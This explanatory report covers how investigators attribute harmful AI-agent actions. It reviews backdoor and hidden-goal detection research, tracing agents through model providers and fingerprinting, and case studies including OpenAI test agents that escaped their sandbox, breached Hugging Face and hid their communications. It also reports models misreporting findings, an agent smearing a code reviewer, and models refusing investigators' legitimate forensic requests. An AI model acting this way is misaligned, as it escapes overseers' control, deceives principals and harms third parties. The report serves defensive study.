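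The benchmark is also easier than a real inquiry in one respect, because the detector could see the malicious text on the screen, which it could not do if the text had been planted in the agent's memory three months earlier. The internal cases are mistakes by agents with no persistent aim of their own, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a detector could tell a subverted agent from a misaligned one that is pursuing its own aim. The detectors ran on models from 2025, and current models may do better.

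### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

If the model is still under suspicion, investigators compare it with a copy they have reason to trust. The simplest method is to compare cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each model's file that change if even one parameter is altered. If the hash differs from that of the supplier's original, somebody changed the model after release. That points to subversion unless the agency's own technicians made the change, for instance by training the model further for local tasks. A matching hash rules out changes to the file after release, but not earlier tampering.

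Investigators can then give both copies the material the agent read. If only the agency's copy does harm, the cause is probably something that happened to that copy. If both do, the problem was already in the release and could be either misalignment or a backdoor from the original training.

Sometimes there is no clean original. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get round this by making a substitute. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network as it processes text. They do this on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. One of their scores for a new prompt *x* adds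 up the distance between the two models' activations at every layer:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(substitute, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A high score on a subject means that the suspect does something there that the substitute never learned to do. Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, so an investigator can find the right subject without guessing the trigger's exact words.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. The rankings for eight models with backdoors scored from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 means that all the relevant groups came top, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. One backdoor, similar to what a foreign intelligence service might want, slanted the model's answers in favour of redistributing wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The ranking for that model scored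 0.63 overall but 0.32 when the researchers counted only the ten highest-ranked groups, so an analyst who read only those ten could have missed much of the evidence.

The prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen because they were close to the triggers, which helped. The method also does not identify the cause of a behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues apply it to deliberate backdoors and to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. A high score therefore shows investigators where to look, but they still have to work out whether anyone planted the behaviour.

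### Searching for a backdoor or a hidden aim

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the best-known scanner, which looks for three signs of a backdoor. First, when a trigger appears, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less varied. Second, models with backdoors tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the behaviour, sometimes including the trigger. Third, parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, finds suspicious strings in it and ranks them by these signs.

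*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If an official thought there was a 20 percent chance of such a backdoor, a clean scan at that detection rate would lower that estimate to about 3 percent. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, and a spy would probably prefer that kind. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs of memorised data.

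Other methods examine the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switch from English to French or German when a fixed trigger appears, and separated their internal activity into features. Some features were almost perfect indicators that a prompt contained the trigger, but they did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. An investigator who finds a feature that responds to a suspected trigger should therefore run a counterfactual test inside the model, by switching the feature off and checking whether the behaviour stops.

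A hidden aim may have no trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and tried to identify the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write varied opening passages for the model under test to continue.

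Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models, and an adversary can choose a method that makes detection harder. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80 percent of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

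The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. It was also told that there was something to find. An agency examining a model that may have nothing to find would also get ten guesses, but these experiments give no false-alarm rate for judging them. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably find more.

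A rare and specific trigger that produces harmful behaviour is strong evidence of subversion, because a model is unlikely to learn one by accident. A harmful tendency that appears in many situations is more consistent with misalignment, though a saboteur could also have trained it in. Finding nothing in a large model is currently very weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Checking the supply chain

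One company may have trained an agent's model and another adapted it, while others supplied data, software libraries, tool descriptions or computers. Investigators trace each part back to its source and check who changed it and when. They also scan the model files for ordinary malware because, as Microsoft points out, an attacker can hide code there that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

An unauthorised change shortly before the agent first misbehaved points to subversion. If unrelated customers report the same fault and no adversary would obviously gain from it, misalignment in the product is more likely. A complete set of approvals is only weak evidence against subversion, because an attack on the supplier would reach the agency through an approved update.

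### Working on classified systems

Classified networks make several of these steps harder. The person with the skill to examine the agent may lack clearance for the documents it read, and those with clearance may be unable to share the logs with anyone else. Detectors such as DeAction depend on a capable language model, which investigators would need on the same network. But having no internet connection also helps investigators, because it leaves an adversary fewer ways in. They can concentrate on imported documents, software updates and people with access.

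Logs may be missing for innocent reasons. An office that built its own agent may never have turned on full recording, and security staff may have deleted sensitive text on schedule. Missing logs point to subversion only if someone removed them outside the normal schedule. Without a record of the agent's inputs, investigators can test possible causes but can't be sure they have reproduced the original episode.

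Often the most serious obstacle is that only the supplier holds the model's weights, or parameters. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on a model the agency can reach only through the supplier's service. Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs the suspect model's internal activations. The agency still holds the agent's memory, instructions and tools and can preserve and test them, but the supplier could withdraw the exact model version before the tests are finished.

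The *AuditBench* results are somewhat encouraging because the investigating agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internal activity. But the most successful tool required the suspect model to continue raw text without the usual conversational format, and a supplier may not offer customers that option. The agency therefore has to rely on the company whose product is under suspicion for most tests of the model.

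### When the supplier is a suspect

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can regard its own supplier as the source of unwanted influence. The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September.

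*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers. The majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also cited a disagreement between Anthropic and the department over whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The judges held that the President and the Secretary of War were responsible for balancing the competing risks.

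Anthropic argued that its exclusion was arbitrary, went beyond what the law allowed and violated the Constitution. The appeals court rejected all three arguments, finding that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI. In August, though, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in a case about a separate designation under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for its actions "slim". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department had used a rarely invoked statute when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

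The reasons Stanciuc reports concern restrictions that Anthropic had set openly, not a hidden backdoor. Such restrictions are arguably still a security risk, because a commander needs to know a system will work, and a refusal can do as much damage in an operation as sabotage. But a customer can read a published restriction and plan around it, or buy from another supplier, which isn't possible with covert influence. Both points seem right, and they suggest that an investigator should distinguish open restrictions from covert influence even if procurement law does not.

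An agent that failed to carry out an order may have done what its supplier intended, in which case it was neither misaligned by the supplier's standards nor under a foreign state's control. Investigators can ask the supplier for its list of restrictions and test whether an untouched copy of the same version refuses the same request. If it does, and a listed restriction covers the request, they have probably found the explanation. A refusal that matches nothing on the list could be due to misalignment, tampering or a restriction that the supplier did not disclose.

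The supplier's explanation can't settle that last possibility, because the supplier has an interest in the answer. Suppliers could deposit a copy of the weights with a government laboratory before deployment, so that cleared examiners could run the tests themselves. Suppliers would have reason to object, since the weights are among their most valuable assets and the laboratory would be an obvious target for theft.

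## Tracing an unknown agent from outside

When a harmful agent belongs to someone else, investigators can't rerun the episode or inspect the model. They have only the traces it left on the victim's machines and the networks it crossed, such as its requests, commands and written text. Governments have long used such traces to investigate human intruders. Many of the same methods help identify an agent, but they are much less useful for determining whether anyone set its goal.

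### How investigators trace a human intruder

Investigators rarely identify a hacker from a single clue. They find out who rented the servers behind the attack, compare the malicious software with samples from earlier attacks, and look for habits such as regular working hours. They also ask who would want what the intruder took. Intelligence services may also have intercepted messages or a source inside the group responsible.

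Each clue is weak because attackers hijack other people's servers and copy each other's tools. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that, according to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the fact that an attack came from a government's own computers is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. The manual is an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

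Many analysts organise their clues with the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, which describes an attack by four linked corners:

- *Adversary*: whoever is behind the attack.
- *Capability*: the tools and skills the attack required.
- *Infrastructure*: the machines, addresses and accounts it used.
- *Victim*: the people or systems it hit.

Analysts use the known corners to work out the missing ones. Suppose a shipyard contractor (the victim) finds a program (the capability) that sends its files to a rented server (the infrastructure). If the same customer rented a server used in an attack on a navy the year before, the two attacks probably have the same adversary. Analysts can work from the other three corners for months without knowing who the adversary is.

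An AI agent changes how useful some of the corners are for identifying the attacker. Rare malware narrows the list of suspects, but a commercial model narrows it only to that model's customers. Agents can also write new code for each target, which leaves investigators no earlier sample to compare it with. The adversary might be a state, a criminal or only the agent itself.

Operators can still make mistakes that reveal which agent they are using. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified both the model and the software running it because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

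### What the traces of an agent show

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give the fullest survey of the traces an agent might leave. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation about how to detect AI systems outside human control, and built two threat models based on the Diamond Model.

In the "power-seeking agent" model, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. It takes these wherever it can find them, so its victims are incidental. It has no associates or ideology to trace, but investigators can initially trace it through the laboratory that built it, its training, and the deployment that gave it the opportunity to act. This becomes harder as the agent acquires its own machines.

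In the "institutional compromise" model, an organisation gives an agent access to important systems and the agent exceeds its remit. The researchers' hypothetical example is a defence ministry's logistics agent that gradually reroutes supplies until forward units run short in a war. The responsible system is known, but it is hard to notice that anything is wrong. An unknown agent on a victim's network is therefore closer to the power-seeking model.

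Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility (how easily analysts could detect it today) and detection value (how much it would reveal). Both models exclude agents that people deliberately direct to do harm, so a high value means that a trace is good evidence of an AI out of control once analysts have set human direction aside. The last column below covers what the ratings leave out. It applies to the seven traces most relevant to an unknown agent:

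| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | Does it show whether someone directed the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work far more thorough than the task needed, or great skill spent on a trivial target | High | High | No; a directed agent could do the same |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Not by itself, but it can lead to an account |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the agent on new machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High | No, though payment for the machines may identify someone |
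| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium | Sometimes, if a key or account belongs to a known operator |
| Recurring habits in domain names, cloud providers or wording | Medium | Medium | No; it can link attacks to one another |
| Odd decisions, or a whole attack carried out without outside help | Medium | Medium | Weakly, if the decision would have served nobody |
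| Activity that continues without human pauses | Medium | Low | No |

The other five traces are more useful for monitoring systems whose owner is known. They are users' transcripts of AI misbehaviour, plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing, procurement records and similar filings, incident databases, and software suppliers' security records.

Three of the specialists assessed how to tell an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing, and all three distrusted timing as evidence. Continuous activity can reveal a machine, and one interviewee described an agent that worked on a code repository for 56 hours without a break. But attackers and defenders have competed over timing for years, and an agent could work only during office hours. An agent with no deadline might also work at an ordinary pace without trying to hide anything.

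The specialists put more trust in the amount of work done, because a human intruder has limited time and energy and usually does the minimum. One specialist said that a person might disguise a single function in a program, while an autonomous AI might disguise the whole codebase. Another sign was a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as state-level techniques used against a barely defended target.

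These are sensible ways to tell a machine's work from a person's, but they provide little evidence of who set the goal. If a foreign service tells an agent to steal one file and lets it choose the method, the agent may be just as thorough as one that nobody sent. A mismatch between skill and target is also becoming less informative, because anyone who can rent a capable model can now apply great skill to a trivial target.

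A third sign, the absence of purchases in online markets, has the same weakness. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or tools there, which leaves a trail. An autonomous agent might do everything itself, but so might a directed agent with the same abilities. One interviewee also expected a rogue agent to repair the security hole it had used in order to keep others out. Criminals have done this for years to stop rivals taking over machines they control, although the researchers describe it as having no direct human counterpart.

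The evidence is limited. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the specialists knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. One specialist pointed out that network defenders do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know this to stop it. Without those records, nobody can check how often a supposed sign of autonomy appears in attacks that a person ordered.

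### Goals that analysts cannot reconstruct

Analysts rely heavily on motive in ordinary attribution. When they discover a new Russian-backed hacking group, they already have decades of research on what the Russian government wants. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees called a rogue agent a "decontextualised threat", because no comparable knowledge exists about what its goals might be.

The researchers give the example of an agent tasked with getting its code accepted by a software project. When a human reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. The attack makes some sense given the task, but an investigator who saw only the attack would probably look for a rival or a personal enemy.

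The lack of an apparent motive is weak evidence that an attack had no human author, because analysts may not know what a foreign government is planning. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake. An uncontrolled agent looking for computing power might break into a weapons laboratory for its powerful computers, and its choice of victim would look like espionage.

Analogies to human attackers fail in other ways too. In conventional attribution, investigators try to identify the attacker, but here they must first work out what kind of event they are seeing. The possibilities Bollinger and colleagues list include misalignment, compromise by a person, normal operation in unusual conditions, and a performance staged for commercial reasons. They cite a social network meant only for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people had run or directed a significant share of the accounts.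 Speed also matters, because an agent might finish in hours what a human group would spread over months, and the group would normally make mistakes in that time.

Some of the specialists thought it was misguided to look for differences between AI and human attackers. One software engineer called the search futile and recommended applying the same security measures to both. That is good advice for stopping an intrusion, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether to accuse another government.

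The choice of victim can show an operator's aim, even if the operator gives only one order. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, imagine a state that tells an agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent breaks into the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before polling day. It wipes the voter records the day before the printing. The state sends no later commands that investigators could intercept. The target and date would still suggest that somebody wanted to disrupt the election, but they would not identify which government was responsible.

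Dubber and Lazar also consider a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if its government is destroyed or cut off from the internet. Investigators would find nobody who ordered the attack that day, even though the state had directed it, perhaps years earlier.

### Following the agent to its model provider

The most promising route from an unknown agent to a person runs through the company hosting its model. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint" (inference means running a trained model). One specialist told them that a leading model needs at least eight to 16 specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few operators own such equipment, so most agents rely on a model that runs elsewhere. The route works like this:

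1. The agent's software runs on a machine that its operator owns, rents or has broken into.
2. Before each action, that machine sends the provider the agent's instructions and the latest results, such as a list of files on the victim's server.
3. The provider's model chooses the next action and sends it back, and the provider logs the exchange against a customer's account.
4. The agent carries out the action and the cycle repeats, adding to the provider's log each time.
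5. If investigators can match the attack to those exchanges, they can ask the provider whose account it was.

One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the traffic alone only suggests that a machine is using a model, and it rarely stands out because so many developers use models this way every day.

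The matching step is difficult because only the victim can see what happened on its network, and only the provider can see the account behind the agent. In the Hugging Face case, attribution came only when the victim's investigation connected with OpenAI's.

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to join the two halves. An authorised body, such as a police force, places distinctive material where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks providers to search their logs for that material within a narrow time window. In the simplest version, the material is an invented reference code, and the researchers report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide.

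A code can be lost, however, when an agent summarises what it reads before passing it to the model, as many do. The researchers therefore also use combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. For conversations, they listed 30 writing patterns. If the authority secretly picks five of these, there are 142,506 possible combinations. The provider then looks for sessions that contain most of the five.

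How many matches the provider requires makes a large difference. Suppose each pattern appears by chance in a tenth of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, and 10,000 sessions are active in the window. Then unrelated sessions would match as follows:

| Patterns required | Chance that an unrelated session matches | Expected false matches in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 86 |
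| At least 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 5 |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

A strict rule produces fewer false matches but is more likely to miss the right session if one pattern gets lost on the way. The method therefore gives investigators a ranked list of candidates, and they need other evidence before treating an account holder as a suspect.

Once investigators have found the right session, its log is the best evidence from outside the agent about who set the goal, because it includes the operator's instructions to the model. Instructions to break into the victim's network point to a directed agent. If the operator asked only for something harmless, investigators can search what the agent read for instructions from someone else, as they would with their own agent. The operator's instructions can be a pretence, so investigators still need to compare them with what the agent did.

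Identifying an agent's account is also not enough to show that a government ordered the operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* calls for separate evidence of which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. In an example involving China, a US government advisory identifies the actor behind an operation but no commander who authorised it. A provider's records might likewise name a front company that rented the model without showing which official, if any, gave the order.

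### When the provider's records are no help

This route fails when the agent doesn't use an outside provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run one privately. *Who Owns This Agent?* excludes these agents from its method. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an agent running entirely on its operator's hardware leaves almost no traces of its own for an outside observer. The victim still sees the attack, but no company has an account to look up.

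Several of their interviewees downplayed this problem. One said that models on home computers costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". That may reassure a company worried about amateurs, but an intelligence service can buy much more powerful hardware. Suitable models are also easy to find. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 open-weight models that people had altered to remove safety restrictions and that had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The altered models complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 percent for the originals.

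The chokepoint is therefore least useful against the operators that governments most want to identify. It works better against criminals, careless companies and state groups that value the best commercial model over secrecy. Operators who use an open-weight model can still leave an account trail if they rent it from an inference provider.

When an account is stolen, the provider's records look complete but identify the account's owner instead of whoever used it. Either a foreign service or an uncontrolled agent might use a stolen access key, so the theft doesn't show which was responsible. Payment details and login addresses may reveal that someone other than the customer used the account. Some providers also let customers open accounts under a pseudonym.

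Records of the agent's instructions may not exist either by the time anyone asks for them, because some providers let business customers switch off logging or have stored records deleted. A provider may also refuse to cooperate. *Who Owns This Agent?* assumes an honest provider that answers authorised requests, but this is a strong assumption when the company is based in the country under suspicion.

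### Recognising the model from what it writes and does

If investigators can identify the model an agent uses, they know which providers to ask. *Say Shibboleth* tests whether a defender can do this when, like a real victim, it sees only what reaches its own computers. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords. To get the passwords, an agent has to fill in a field naming its model and write several short texts, such as a risk assessment.

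The researchers tested 15 models on different hacking tasks. After they discarded names that agents often give falsely, the names the agents gave identified the right model in 84 to 90 percent of runs. Writing style was much less reliable, identifying the right model in 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. To compare styles, the researchers counted short sequences of letters in each text and turned the counts into a list of numbers. They then averaged these lists over a run and picked the known model with the most similar average. Using style only when an agent gave no believable name raised accuracy to between 90 and 92 percent.

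They had to discard so many names because models often misidentify themselves. Of 16,925 names the agents gave, 7,854 referred to a different model. One agent running Grok 4.6 used 41 different names in a single run, even counting variant spellings as one name. Thirteen of the 15 models falsely gave the name of the same retired version of Anthropic's Claude. Claude's name in an intruder's messages is therefore little reason to blame Anthropic or its customers, and if the name is false, that doesn't show that anyone tried to frame them.

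Deception reduces the reliability of an agent's stated name much more than that of its style. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92 percent of runs, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The classifier still identified the right model from its style in 77 percent of runs, down from 81 percent. These style figures are higher than in the main test partly because they cover just six models on one task, and the classifier already had examples of those models doing that task.

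Other studies identify agents by their actions. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examined agents that use web browsers. On every set of tasks, most of the models scored above 70 percent on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications, and the best reached 96.1 percent. The classifier relied heavily on timing at first. After the researchers added five-second delays and retrained it, it relied more on where agents clicked and which keys they pressed. This fits the specialists' view that timing is the easiest sign to lose.

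Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. Harnesses differ in small technical ways, such as how long they wait for a slow command to finish. One decoy delayed its answer by 150 seconds and recorded when the agent gave up. Tests like this identified the correct harness from four candidates in 92 percent of runs.

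All these accuracy figures come from tests in which the researchers knew the possible answers. *AgentTrace* (2026), another method for identifying an agent's hidden model, explicitly defines the task as choosing from a known list of candidates. A state's private model wouldn't be on any such list, so a classifier that must choose from the list would name the most similar public model instead. An operator who knows how a test works could also try to defeat it, so published methods will probably become less reliable.

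Correctly identifying an agent's model and harness does not show whether anyone directed it. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal and a careless company can all use the same ones, and an agent that escapes its owner's control may keep using them. The identification is more useful for linking attacks. If the same unusual combination appears in attacks on three ministries, investigators can pool the evidence, and an operator's mistake in one case may help them investigate the other two.

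### Giving agents identifiers

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if each agent carried an identifier recording who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, argues for "thin identity", a reliable link from an agent's actions to a human principal. It compares this with the rules that require banks to verify their customers. Bollinger and colleagues mention a simpler proposal, a marker on an AI's output to tell other systems that no person wrote it, but this would not show whom the AI was acting for.

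*How to Count AIs* recognises the main obstacle, which is that people who create agents would generally prefer that nobody could trace the agents' actions to them. A law could require identifiers and punish companies that leave them off, but it would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service that runs its own models or a criminal using somebody else's account.

As long as few agents carry identifiers, investigators can learn almost nothing from a missing one. If nearly all lawful agents carried them, an agent without one would be suspicious, but investigators still couldn't tell whether a hostile operator had left it off or the agent had lost it after escaping its owner's control. A valid identifier can also mislead them. If an outsider subverts an embassy's agent and uses it to attack someone else, the agent still carries the embassy's identifier, so the target would trace the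 attack to the embassy, which is also a victim.

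## Two intrusions and how their origin was established

Model providers' records helped establish the origin of two large intrusions. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that a foreign state's hackers were directing agents that did most of the work. In 2026 OpenAI found that the agents inside another company's systems were its own and that nobody had sent them there.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, closed accounts and warned victims. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it calls GTG-1002 had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions,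 chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several Claude agents. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of their requests. In one example, the agents spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to keep.

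Anthropic's case that people directed the campaign rests on what those people did in those few minutes. They chose the targets and decided when the agents could move from exploring a network to attacking it, when the agents could use stolen passwords to go further, and what the agents should finally take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

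The operators also lied to the agents, claiming to work for legitimate security companies and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. An investigator who recovered only the agents' reasoning might therefore have mistaken the intrusion for an authorised security test. Anthropic could check that story against what the same accounts were doing to about 30 organisations.

### What Anthropic left out

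The company also concluded with "high confidence" that the operators belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published no grounds for this. The report describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and its targets would suit an intelligence service, but several countries have services that fit this description. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests a large organisation, though criminals also sell access to one another. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, so investigators had little custom malware to compare with earlier Chinese operations.

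Anthropic presumably had payment details and login addresses too, and the authorities it worked with may have given it intelligence. It published none of this and named no victims. Several security researchers complained that the report also lacked indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that would let defenders search their own networks and check Anthropic's account of the attack. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could.

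Parts of Anthropic's own account support the doubts about autonomy. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its results. The announcement also said at first that the agents had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

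These doubts don't weaken the finding that people directed the campaign, because if the agents did less than Anthropic estimated, people did more. The missing evidence is a bigger problem for the link to China. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting victims and sources, but a foreign government asked to act on the finding would have to take the company's word or rely on its own intelligence.

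### Who knew what in July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was running the test on its own models and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached it through a server that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might hold material from the test.

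The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Knows nothing | One team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | Knows nothing | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
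| 5–7 July | Knows nothing | After an outage, responders find that the package server has been taken over, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in; staff detect them and cut them off | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by an autonomous agent, model unknown; has told the police | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
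| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, a customer | Asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | Still has no public suspect | An alert about its own systems leads to ExploitGym; sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and reports them |
| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

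Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote up OpenAI's August talk on the incident, dates the company's first inquiry a day earlier. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI's staff had found the credentials in an account on an outside storage service where their agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already dealt with two of them because the intruder in its systems had taken them.

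A matching credential is not proof by itself, because the 14 Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected were already exposed on the internet, and an unrelated thief could have found them too. But Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package server. It would be hard to explain all three matches as coincidence.

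OpenAI's first public account left out this exchange. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity on its own systems. But Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company did not realise its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

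The discovery also depended on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look. It already held records that could identify the intruder, but its incident responders did not know there was anything to search for. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much its agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of both in May.

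### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine and first tried using leading commercial AI models to help sort them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's. The staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

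The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent outside the company for analysis. They finished in hours what they said would normally take days. The model also helped them decode material that the agents had encrypted. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

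This work may have helped trace the agents as well as repair the damage, because Hugging Face could recognise OpenAI's list of credentials only if it knew what its own intruder had taken. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this work. OpenAI found the credentials independently, but either company could have learned less from them if Hugging Face had still been waiting for a usable model.

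Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A government agency might find this harder than a private company, because it may not be allowed to use a Chinese model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could have removed the option Hugging Face used.

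### What an investigator could have concluded on 17 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, an investigator could be fairly sure that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face had recorded thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, and the software running the agent looked like a tool for security research. The company did not know which model was involved, and suggested it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to a developer that had reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test.

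The agents' behaviour looked like espionage. They had taken credentials for cloud services and internal networks, copied private source code and hidden their communications on public websites, mostly over a weekend. Many companies download AI models from Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could use it to reach them. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which the company later acknowledged that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws.

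Some of the agents' messages would also have suggested a human commander. One agent told the others to hold while it prepared to copy data. When another agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In Anthropic's 2025 case, people had given the approval at moments like these. An investigator who intercepted only the messages could easily have assumed that people were giving it here too.

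What the agents took was the best clue that this was something else. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The answers to a hacking test would be useful to an agent taking it but of little use to a spy. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the events Hugging Face examined were also full of agents' monologues and benchmark code.

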